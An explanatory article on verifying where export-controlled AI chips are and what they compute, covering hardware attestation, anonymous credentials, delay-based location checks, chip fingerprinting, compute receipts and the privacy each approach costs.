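# Location privacy in hardware checks on AI chips and in anonymous credentials

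## What do a chip check and an anonymous credential each have to prove?

Hardware attestation and anonymous credentials both use cryptography to prove something to a remote party. In attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity, software or state, and the remote party checks the signature. An anonymous credential is a signed credential that its holder can prove valid without revealing an identifier. Attestation has been proposed as a tool for export control because governments want to know where advanced AI chips are and what their owners run on them. Anonymous credentials come from privacy research. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025) recounts that the cryptographer David Chaum envisioned them in 1985 and that constructions followed in the early 2000s. They are relevant to chip checks because a check that identifies the device every time also builds up a record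 of that device.

### AI chips and export control

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very many multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running a neural network. Developers train the largest models on clusters of tens of thousands or more of these chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual case for regulating AI through its chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, and a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the supply chain. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them need not affect much other computing.

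The United States restricts exports of these chips to keep its technological lead and to limit military and surveillance uses by adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls and decides on licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. One condition is that the applicant must list remote end users, meaning customers who would use the chips over a network, if they or their ultimate parent companies are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places.

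A licence specifies who may receive a chip, but it isn't evidence of where the chip is a year later. O'Gara and colleagues cite signs that chips have been diverted to controlled countries on a large scale. Chip checks are a proposed way to get evidence of where chips are after delivery.

### How a device proves what it is

Chip checks and anonymous credentials both rely on digital signatures. A signer generates two linked numbers, a secret key *sk* and a public key *pk*. The signer uses *sk* to compute a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*) on a message *m*. Anyone who has *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows only *pk* cannot produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages of their choice.

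A public key *pk* is only a number, so a certificate ties it to a device or a person. To issue one, a certification authority signs *pk* together with a list of the holder's attributes. A higher authority may certify the first authority's key in turn, and so on up to a root key that the checker already trusts. These certificates form a certificate chain.

In attestation the signer is a machine. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model, separate the verifier, which appraises the device's evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result; one organisation can be both. Nvidia has published little about the inner workings of its own scheme, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100 chip, partly by intercepting the software's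 exchanges with the hardware. It runs roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. At start-up the chip mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and certifies that key with the device identity key.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number for one use only. The chip must put the nonce into its signed report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, so a recording of an old report fails.
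3. The verifier assembles a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root. It substitutes its own copy of the root, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The chip returns its report, signed with the attestation key. The report holds 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of some component, such as a piece of firmware.
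5. The verifier fetches signed reference values for that firmware and driver from Nvidia and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

The nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the challenge went out, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in the report may be older than the signature. Because one of the certificates in step 3 is unique to the chip, Nvidia can use the revocation query to log which chip somebody is checking, and when.

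On the H100, attestation is part of the trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates code and data from whoever operates the machine. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a TEE encrypts memory with keys the operator never has, detects tampering, and provides a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. On Nvidia's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid found that throughput fell by 10–13% for training across eight chips and by about 1–3% for well-configured inference (running a finished model), so speed is no longer much of an objection to using a TEE for inference.

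The threat model is a bigger worry. A TEE protects a tenant from the hardware's operator. In a government check, the operator is the party with a reason to cheat and has the chip on its own premises. Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the circuits. O'Gara and colleagues judge that the physical security of current TEEs does not address untrusted operators.

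### Four different questions

Someone checking a chip may want to know whether it is genuine, whether its holder is allowed to have it, whether it is in the right region, and what it is doing. The procedure above shows only whether the chip is genuine and what state its firmware is in.

Whether a chip is permitted depends on facts outside the chip, such as who owns it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that allows only its own laptops onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, BIS export guidance (2026) confirms that a licence is required if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A chip may therefore need a licence because of who receives it, even if it is in a country that raises no concern. O'Gara and colleagues propose keeping the chips' public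 keys in a registry so that a verifier can compare an attestation with an ownership record.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation does not establish where a machine physically is. One proposed remedy is to time the chip's signed reply to a server at a known location. To prove what it has been doing, the chip would sign readings from internal meters, such as the number of operations performed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying chip location and verifying computing workload as separate unsolved problems.

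The same questions apply to people. A website operator may want to know whether a credential is real, whether its holder is old enough or has paid, where the holder lives, and what the holder is asking for.

An ordinary signature can carry the answer to any of these questions, but it also identifies the signer. The function Verify takes *pk* as an input, so nobody can check a signature without knowing which key made it. After each check, the verifier has a record (*pk*, *t*, *a*) of the key, the time and the answer, and can sort these records by *pk* to get each key's history. Suppose a chip answers "Malaysia" every month for a year and then "United Arab Emirates". Each answer reveals little alone, but the series shows that the chip was moved and perhaps sold, and the registry lists its owner. Signatures also make a leak worse, because anyone who obtains the records and the public keys can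 confirm that the records are authentic. A conventional certificate discloses even more, because the holder cannot show it without revealing every attribute in it.

### Proving a fact without a name

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a web standard, describes three roles in a credential system. An issuer makes claims about a subject and signs them, a holder keeps the resulting credential, and a verifier receives a proof derived from it. The holder need not be the subject. For example, a parent can hold a child's credential, and a company could hold one about its chips. Attestation can work the same way. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, a device submits its evidence to one appraiser, which in effect acts as an issuer by returning a signed result that the device presents elsewhere.

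To keep the name out of such a proof, cryptographers rely on commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A sudoku laid out in cards illustrates both. Anna wants to convince Ben that she has solved the puzzle without revealing the solution. She lays the printed clues face up and her own digits face down. The face-down cards are commitments, because Ben cannot read them and Anna can no longer change them. Ben picks a row, column or box at random. Anna gathers its nine cards, shuffles them and turns them over, and Ben sees each digit from 1 to 9 once. He has learned nothing about which digit goes where, because he could have shuffled nine such cards himself. If Anna's solution is wrong, at least one of the 27 rows, columns and boxes is wrong, so Ben catches her with a probability of at least 1/27. If they play 200 rounds with a fresh layout each time, a cheat's chance of escaping is at most (26/27)²⁰⁰,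 or about 1 in 1,900.

A digital commitment is a number such as *C* = *H*(*v*, *r*), where *H* is a hash function, *v* the hidden value and *r* a long random number. It has to be hiding (*C* reveals nothing useful about *v*) and binding (nobody can later produce a different value that matches *C*). The random number is essential when *v* is a country, because without it anyone could hash the names of the world's two hundred or so countries and see which one matches. A zero-knowledge proof about *C* can then show that *v* is on a list of permitted countries without revealing which country it is, but it cannot show that *v* is true. Sporny and colleagues describe the same limit for credentials in general, where a valid signature establishes who made a claim but the verifier must still decide whether to believe it.

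Anonymous credentials, which cryptographers build from tools such as blind signatures and BBS signatures, aim for unlinkability, which means that nobody can tell that two uses came from the same holder. Slamanig distinguishes three strengths of unlinkability. Verifiers who share their records should not be able to match a holder's visits. The issuer should not learn where the holder uses the credential. The hardest to achieve is that both protections should hold even if the issuer and verifiers pool all their data. GovStack's *Cross-Cutting Requirements*, a specification for digital wallets, warns that keys, random numbers, timestamps and even version numbers can link one use to another.

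The privacy that unlinkability gives also depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of holders who could have given the same proof. Slamanig notes that a scheme can count as unlinkable with only two people in the group. A proof that some genuine H200 in Iceland is replying would hide very little if one firm owned every H200 there.

Whatever signature scheme they use, an anonymous credential and a chip check have to prove different things. A cinema needs to know that a customer is an adult, but not which adult. An agency that has licensed 10,000 chips wants to verify the location of each one, and if replies are anonymous, a single chip in the right country could answer all 10,000 challenges. A private chip check would have to hide which chip is replying and still prevent one chip from answering for the others.

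### Whose privacy, and what kind of location

Privacy means different things to the parties involved with a chip. The table lists what each could lose. It is mostly inferred from what the records would contain, since large-scale chip checks have little history of leaks to learn from.

| Party | If a location history leaked | If an activity history leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Where its computing capacity is, how fast it grows, when it sells or moves hardware | Timing and scale of unannounced training runs |
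| Cloud operator | Addresses and stock of its sites, useful to thieves, saboteurs and competitors | How busy its machines are, and with what kind of work |
| Tenant (a customer renting chips) | Where its models and data are | What it is developing and how much it spends |
| Individual user | Home, workplace and movements | Which services the person uses, when and for what |
| State | Sites of military and intelligence computing | Capabilities and priorities |

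O'Gara and colleagues treat company secrets and government computing as the most serious concerns, and add that leaks, or just the fear of them, could push rival developers to hurry. Reuel and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware monitoring against people who use chips for legitimate purposes. For most individuals, though, the direct risk comes from the credential they log in with, which may disclose a lot about them. They reach AI through an account with a company and own no data-centre chip, so the chip's location discloses little about them. W3C's *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* raises the concern that convenient access to government-issued credentials will do harm on the web. A measure that protects one row of the table can therefore leave another exposed. For example, a TEE shields a tenant's data from the cloud operator but does not hide the operator's sites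 from a regulator.

Location information comes in three grades, from least to most revealing: the country, the site and a time series of dated positions. The site is a particular building or campus, and it often reveals the operator too. A time series of a person's positions reveals much about their life. A data-centre chip rarely moves, so its own time series reveals little, but the records of many chips together form an inventory that shows when a cluster grew and when it went offline. Nvidia's own location and monitoring service makes this a practical concern.

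The grades also overlap. If a country has only one data centre with a given type of chip, naming the country identifies the site. A year of daily country-level answers under one key is also a time series. An export rule that depends on destination needs only the country, but detecting diversion requires checking more than once, because an answer from the week after delivery is not evidence of where the chip is during the following year.

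## How can a chip prove roughly where it is?

A chip's own report of its position is weak evidence, because the operator controls the computer around the chip and can feed it false information. In delay-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back quickly, the chip must be close.

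Internet researchers developed the technique for other purposes. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), for example, introduced a way for browsers to check a web server's location from measured delays. Brass and Aarne (2024) adapted the idea to export-controlled chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They point out that most earlier schemes were designed to catch cloud companies that moved customers' data abroad to save money. A chip smuggler may have far more to gain and may sometimes have a government's help.

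### From reply time to distance

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. Suppose that a landmark receives the reply *R* milliseconds after sending its challenge. Part of that time went on travel in both directions along a cable route of length *L*. The rest, *p*, went on everything else, such as queues in routers and the chip's own work in signing the reply:

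*R* = 2*L*/200 + *p*

The landmark knows neither *L* nor *p*. But *p* cannot be negative, and the straight-line distance *d* cannot be longer than the cable, which gives an upper bound:

*d* ≤ *L* ≤ 100 × *R*

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms, and the chip cannot be there. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 km away. Ruling out the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait, would require a reply within a small fraction of a millisecond. Proving that a chip is outside China is therefore much easier than proving that it is in Singapore.

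Processing time loosens the bound quickly. If the same chip spends 10 ms on work that the landmark cannot account for, the reply takes 14 ms and the circle grows by 1,000 km, to 1,400 km. The verifier could subtract a standard allowance for processing, but too large an allowance makes the circle too small. If the verifier allows 10 ms and the operator gets the chip to answer in 2 ms, the calculated circle is 800 km too small and the chip may be outside it.

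An operator can always make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply. This makes the bound less useful but never false, since the chip is still within 100 × *R*. To make the chip look nearer, the reply would have to arrive sooner than the cable allows. The nonce in the challenge stops the operator from preparing a signed reply in advance. Ordinary internet pings lack this protection. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) cites research in which an attacker who could both lengthen and shorten measured delays forged a location to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen target.

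Radio and laser links through air or space are the one exception to the 100 km rule, because they carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, about 50% faster than fibre. A verifier worried about such links can allow 150 km per millisecond of round trip, the limit set by the speed of light. This makes each circle's radius 50% larger, and Brass and Aarne expect, based on some informal tests with real ping times, that honest chips would then often fail the check, perhaps more than half the time.

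A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also stresses. The delay could be due to smuggling, congestion or a roundabout route. Brass and Aarne give an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. The check therefore works best for showing that a chip is not in a particular place. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends it for this purpose, as software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China.

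### Running the check

A later implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and based partly on interviews with seven academics, turns the principle into a procedure:

1. The verifier rents servers in data centres to act as landmarks. It needs them most in countries that import many chips legally and near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks ping one another over known distances, to learn how delay relates to distance in their region.
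3. The chip's owner opens its firewall to the landmarks, since firewalls normally block this kind of traffic.
4. The chip identifies itself with a certificate issued at manufacture. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's general-purpose processor passes the messages on. It must only relay what the AI chip has signed and must have no access to the signing key.
5. The first landmark passes the chip's network address to others near the claimed location. Each times about 20 replies and keeps the fastest, because congestion can only add delay.
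6. Each landmark converts its fastest time into a maximum distance, which is a circle on the map. The chip should be where the circles overlap.
7. The verifier repeats the measurements over hours or days and flags the chip only if the results are consistently suspicious.

The landmarks do all the timing, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock.

In step 2, the outline would fit a curve to the measured pairs of delay and distance so that about 95% of them fall below it. This makes the circles much smaller than the physical limit would, but the limit is no longer certain, because about one pair in twenty was farther apart than the curve allows. The curve also describes the public internet, and Brass and Aarne warn that a chip with a faster private line could appear closer than it is. The strict 100 km rule doesn't have that weakness as long as the signal stays in fibre.

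Brass and Aarne illustrate the check with two hypothetical chips and real ping times. A Japanese company installs the first chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way time is 4.665 ms, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which they take to rule out China. North Korea is partly inside the circle, but they consider it implausible because it is so poorly connected to the global internet. The second chip has been resold and is now in Shanghai. Its one-way time to Osaka is 24.24 ms, which gives a radius of 4,848 km, more than three times the true distance, so the verifier cannot rule out China and has a reason to investigate.

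The ping times in this example come from ordinary data-centre servers, which did not have to sign anything. If signing and relaying added 10 ms that the check could not account for, the radius of the circle for the honest chip in Tokyo would grow to 1,933 km, and the circle would include Shanghai. In East Asia the scheme therefore depends on keeping the processing time short, or at least known and stable.

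Distance to the nearest restricted country also determines how many landmarks the scheme needs. Brass and Aarne think a few landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need about one for each major city or subregion. They estimate a total of several dozen at most. One difficult place is Gdańsk in Poland, which is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so even a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply within about 1 ms.

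### Precision in practice

Published precision varies widely with the number and position of the landmarks. Brass and Aarne give a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods in general. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a system designed to keep working when some landmarks are dishonest, located internet addresses to within 100 km across much of the area it covered. According to the implementation outline, this took 450 landmarks in the United States, while other researchers got similar precision in Europe with 80.

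*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports connection times between a rented machine with an Nvidia B200 and 169 public measurement probes around the world. One probe returned a physically impossible time, probably because its registered location was wrong, and was discarded. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its advertised data centre. The nearest probe measured 0.79 ms, which by the 100 km rule means the machine was within 79 km of that probe. The timings for an older V100 placed it within 270 km of its declared site, in a region where the nearest usable probe was much farther away. In both cases, the timings ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

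These are good results, but nobody was trying to cheat, and the probes timed replies from the host machine rather than signed replies from the chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a rudimentary prototype of the check already works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which uses delays to Nvidia's own servers.

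### Other ways to locate a chip

Most of the alternatives are more precise than timing. The table compares them, with precision figures from Brass and Aarne.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Position to about 3–100 m | Easy to fake; poor reception inside data centres |
| Network topology (nearby radio masts, Wi-Fi networks, internet address) | Position to about 50–500 m in cities | Relies on insecure public systems; usually needs an antenna |
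| Delay-based verification | Maximum distance from a landmark, with an uncertainty of about 10–1,000 km | Needs a powered, connected chip and a secret key |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | Expensive; the operator can stage it |
| Video inspection | The same, from a distance | Fake video |
| Random return request | That a particular chip was within a day or two's shipping | Interrupts use; swapped serial numbers |

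Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and can be faked. Brass and Aarne cite researchers who built a working spoofer for about $200. The implementation outline suggests that authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites could help at sites near a border. Owners would have to install antennas.

Operators can also mislead inspectors who see the hardware themselves. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs and note that a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip is stronger evidence than a sticker.

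Video inspection is cheaper, but AI can now generate a convincing live feed. An auditor can make faking one harder by asking staff to do something unplanned, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. In a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a site such as a US embassy. The deadline is short so that a chip in another country could not arrive in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so a few extra removals would add little burden. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip), about 0.45% were replaced each year.

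Delay-based verification works only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so chips can disappear between the factory and the data centre without missing a check. US authorities have secretly used tracking devices at that stage, putting them in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

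### The CSET study and the cost

The most extensive comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation by satellite, network topology or delay. Only physical inspection and delay-based verification met all four of the study's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. Feldgoise explained the results in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026).

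The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. The team still sees a use for inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results, and CSET's *export controls* page summarises its preferred approach as delay-based checks with a small number of inspections.

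That strongly supports delay-based checks over inspections, as far as the scenarios resemble real smuggling, but it doesn't show that the checks would catch most smuggled chips. Feldgoise says that the checks have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. The scale of smuggling is also uncertain. One estimate is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but investigators and journalists have exposed only a little over ten schemes, so researchers have to model the rest.

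Avellar and Grunewald rate random requests to return chips by post as highly effective, but the CSET team found mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. CSET's caution seems justified, since Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that an owner could move a chip's serial number to another chip or send a replica. Their ratings are qualitative judgements, not test results.

The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. They credit these figures to Brass and Aarne, whose own estimate is lower, at under $1 million to set up the whole scheme and maintain it for several years. Brass and Aarne assume several dozen servers, each costing at most about $3,000 to set up and $6,500 a year to run. At that price, $2.5 million a year would pay for nearly 400 servers, so the higher estimate would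 fit a much denser network. Neither estimate includes paying investigators to follow up failed checks.

Forecasts of when the method could be ready also differ. Avellar and Grunewald list it among methods that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high but allows two to four years. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a former Intel firmware engineer says the firmware update would not be much work for Nvidia. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes the software as a near-term option, but versions with strong protection against tampering as still needing research. This distinction matters for the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require location verification on exported chips using whatever techniques are feasible when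 it becomes law.

### Copied keys and chip fingerprints

The timing locates only the device that signed the reply. If someone copies a chip's secret key, another device can answer from a permitted country while the chip works elsewhere, and the check will still pass. An attacker who controls enough landmarks can also defeat the check by reporting false times. Landmarks inside a restricted country would give the best coverage there, but Brass and Aarne point out that they would also be the easiest for that country's government to reach. The US standards agency NIST (2026) has demonstrated position checks based on quantum physics, which may one day reduce the dependence on secrets that can be copied.

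Brass and Aarne accept that a determined and skilled adversary could evade the check. They expect the check to deter companies that are very afraid of being caught, and probably also those that would cheat only if they could hide it, because a cheater has to produce plausible results every time. For a state that doesn't mind exposure, it would mainly add cost. This makes Avellar and Grunewald's rating of "high" effectiveness look generous, since they define "high" as difficult to evade even for well-resourced buyers with links to a state.

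Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to do without the stored key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between any two chips of the same model, and these affect how quickly each part of a chip can reach shared memory. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a single counter and records the order in which they reach it as the chip's fingerprint.

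An operator could record a fixed fingerprint once and send it again from anywhere. Tee and Happel therefore start each race from a number called a seed, which decides which threads take part and how long each one waits. A new seed gives a new fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the verifier would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. After the sale, the verifier would send one unused seed at a time, check the chip's reply against its records and measure how long the reply took.

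They ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented Nvidia H200s, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and two as the test. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

This result is promising, but the sample was very small. At an error rate of 1.2%, each round of single-run checks on 10,000 chips would produce about 120 wrong matches, even if having more similar chips didn't raise the error rate. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same over a chip's lifetime, or after transport and changes in temperature. They also have not shown that an adversary couldn't simulate a chip well enough to fake its responses.

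Another difficulty is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the verifier has to separate from the travel time. If the run time varied by only 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 ms, or 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem and mention that an operator might speed up the calculation to gain time. With the present program, the fingerprint could help show which chip answered, but it would spoil the measurement of the chip's location.

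A fingerprint also poses a privacy risk that a key does not. A manufacturer can revoke a key and, in a suitable design, issue another, but the owner cannot change a fingerprint because it comes from the silicon. Giving a chip a new pseudonym every month would do little for privacy if each reply also contained something only that chip could produce.

Other people may be able to read the fingerprint too. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* uses a different kind of fingerprint, a map of memory delays across the chip. Any customer can measure it by running an ordinary program, and two customers who compared maps might discover that they had rented the same machine. Tee and Happel's race builds on a 2025 paper by Hohentanner and colleagues about privacy risks in web browsers, where the same kind of measurement can identify a visitor's device.

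### What the check itself discloses

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that a delay-based check would show a chip's approximate region but not its models, data or computations. This is true of the messages, which need to contain only a challenge and a signed reply, but the landmark can record more than the region. Any signed check reveals the key and the time. Here the landmark can also record the greatest distance the chip could have been from it and the network address the reply came from.

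The network address may reveal more than the distance. In one test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, timing from a sparse set of landmarks narrowed the location of a machine in Sofia only to a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, and could not rule out Reykjavik. The paper settled the question by checking the machine's network, which belonged to a Bulgarian telecoms company. A regulator that wanted only the country would also have learned the name of the operator's internet provider. In the seven-step procedure, the first landmark also passes the address on to the others, so every company that hosts a landmark could end up with part of the record.

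The times of a chip's replies show when it was switched on and connected. If its usual delay suddenly changes, someone may have moved it, and Brass and Aarne list detecting such changes among the benefits of regular checks. They also suggest that regulators could use more precise locations to find large clusters of active chips and roughly estimate the size of the model being trained. That would need a resolution of a few kilometres, much finer than an export check requires.

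## How can hardware report what a chip is used for?

A chip in the right country may still do work that a rule restricts. Many such rules depend on how much computation goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), mostly additions and multiplications. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that developers report these figures themselves, and that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check them.

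### Counting operations

The simplest proposal is a signed count of the chip's clock cycles or operations, which O'Gara and colleagues would ideally take inside a TEE. The verifier learns how much work this chip did in a given period, but not the model, data, code or purpose of the work.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power. Nvidia built them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence if the operator wants to cheat. Another design spreads small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance of work that runs down until a new licence arrives. Nobody has shown a working prototype, but ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

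A limit on training computation applies to a whole model, which thousands of chips may work on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed receipts to track a model's computation across chips. Each intermediate result that a chip passes on comes with a receipt that records how much computation the result took. If chips A, B and C used *X*, *Y* and *Z* FLOP on a result, the next receipt records the sum, *X* + *Y* + *Z*. The last receipt can omit the sum and record only that the model took less than some limit *L*.

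The addition is difficult. If chip A sends the same result to B and C, and D later combines their work, a simple sum counts A's work twice. Computation can also enter unnoticed through training data, for instance when one model writes the text that trains another. Petrie and colleagues think these problems are probably solvable.

### A total compared with an hourly log

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 25 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The total is

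10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 25 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the EU's threshold, and the developer could prove it in three ways.

| Signed report | What the verifier learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "Less than 10²⁵ FLOP" | The run was under the threshold | The total, the dates, the number of chips, the model, data and code |
| "8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP" | The size of the run | The dates, the number of chips, the model, data and code |
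| Hourly readings from every chip | Six million readings, which show when the run began and ended, how many chips it used and when they stood idle | The model, data and code |

All three reports give the same answer about the threshold, but the log would be far more useful to a competitor. If the chips' top speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second, a competitor could see from the log that the developer reaches 40% of that speed. Long dips reveal breakdowns, and short bursts of work before the main run reveal experiments. A competitor who knows how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has can also use the exact total to estimate how much text the developer used, because training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment.

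Even yes-or-no answers can reveal private details when combined. A verifier who could choose a new limit each time could narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range with just ten questions. Daily questions about a single limit would reveal the day a run crossed it. To keep the total private, the rule would have to fix both the limit and the dates of the questions.

### Finding undeclared work

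A truthful receipt for one model does not rule out a second, larger one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centres account for their chip-hours and show that too few are left over for a violation. In a 30-day month, the 10,000 chips in the example provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2.8 million chip-hours, even at the chips' top speed. If the operator accounts for 4.5 million, the remaining 2.7 million are too few for such a run within the month. A hidden run could spread over several months, so the verifier would have to carry the remainder forward.

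This kind of accounting intrudes on more people than a receipt for one model, because it has to cover everything the chips do. A company that runs weather simulations would have to account for them. For such cases, Petrie and colleagues suggest a receipt that shows only that a set of chips did no AI work in a given month.

Meters also cannot find chips that nobody has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, therefore treat checks on declared work and the search for undeclared work as separate problems. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

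1. security features built into the chips;
2. taps on the network between chips;
3. sensors outside the chips, such as power meters;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect that cheats could get around the first three until much more research is done. The last three need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear, and for whistleblowing it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. It is also harder to limit what these three reveal, because an engineer's answers in an interview cannot be restricted to "less than 10²⁵ FLOP" as a receipt can.

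### Recognising training from its signals

A verifier could also try to recognise training from outside. Large training runs keep many chips steadily busy and exchanging data in regular patterns, while the load from inference tends to rise and fall with customers' requests. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, power and network traffic, partly for billing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers using power, network, processor and memory signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

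The operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything. O'Gara and colleagues note that an operator trying to avoid detection could add pointless calculations or split the work between several cloud providers. Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would cause many false alarms where training is rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind, it flags about 50 other jobs along with nine or ten training runs.

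What the verifier learns depends on where the classifier runs. If it runs on trusted hardware inside the data centre, the operator only has to send out a label such as "training". A regulator that receives the raw signals instead gets something close to the hourly log.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours physically restricting the connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text for inference but not the updates exchanged in a large training run. An inspector would only have to confirm the wiring and the speed limit, and would not see any code. However, developers are learning to train with less communication, which weakens this restriction. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents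 over ordinary internet connections.

### Re-running parts of a training record

A verifier can test a training record by repeating parts of the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises a 2023 proposal by Shavit in which firmware on the chip regularly saves the model's weights (its parameters at that moment) and computes a hash of them. The verifier holds the hash as a commitment to those weights. Inspectors then pick parts of the record at random. For each part, they start from the saved weights, repeat the training steps on the recorded data and check that the result matches the next saved weights.

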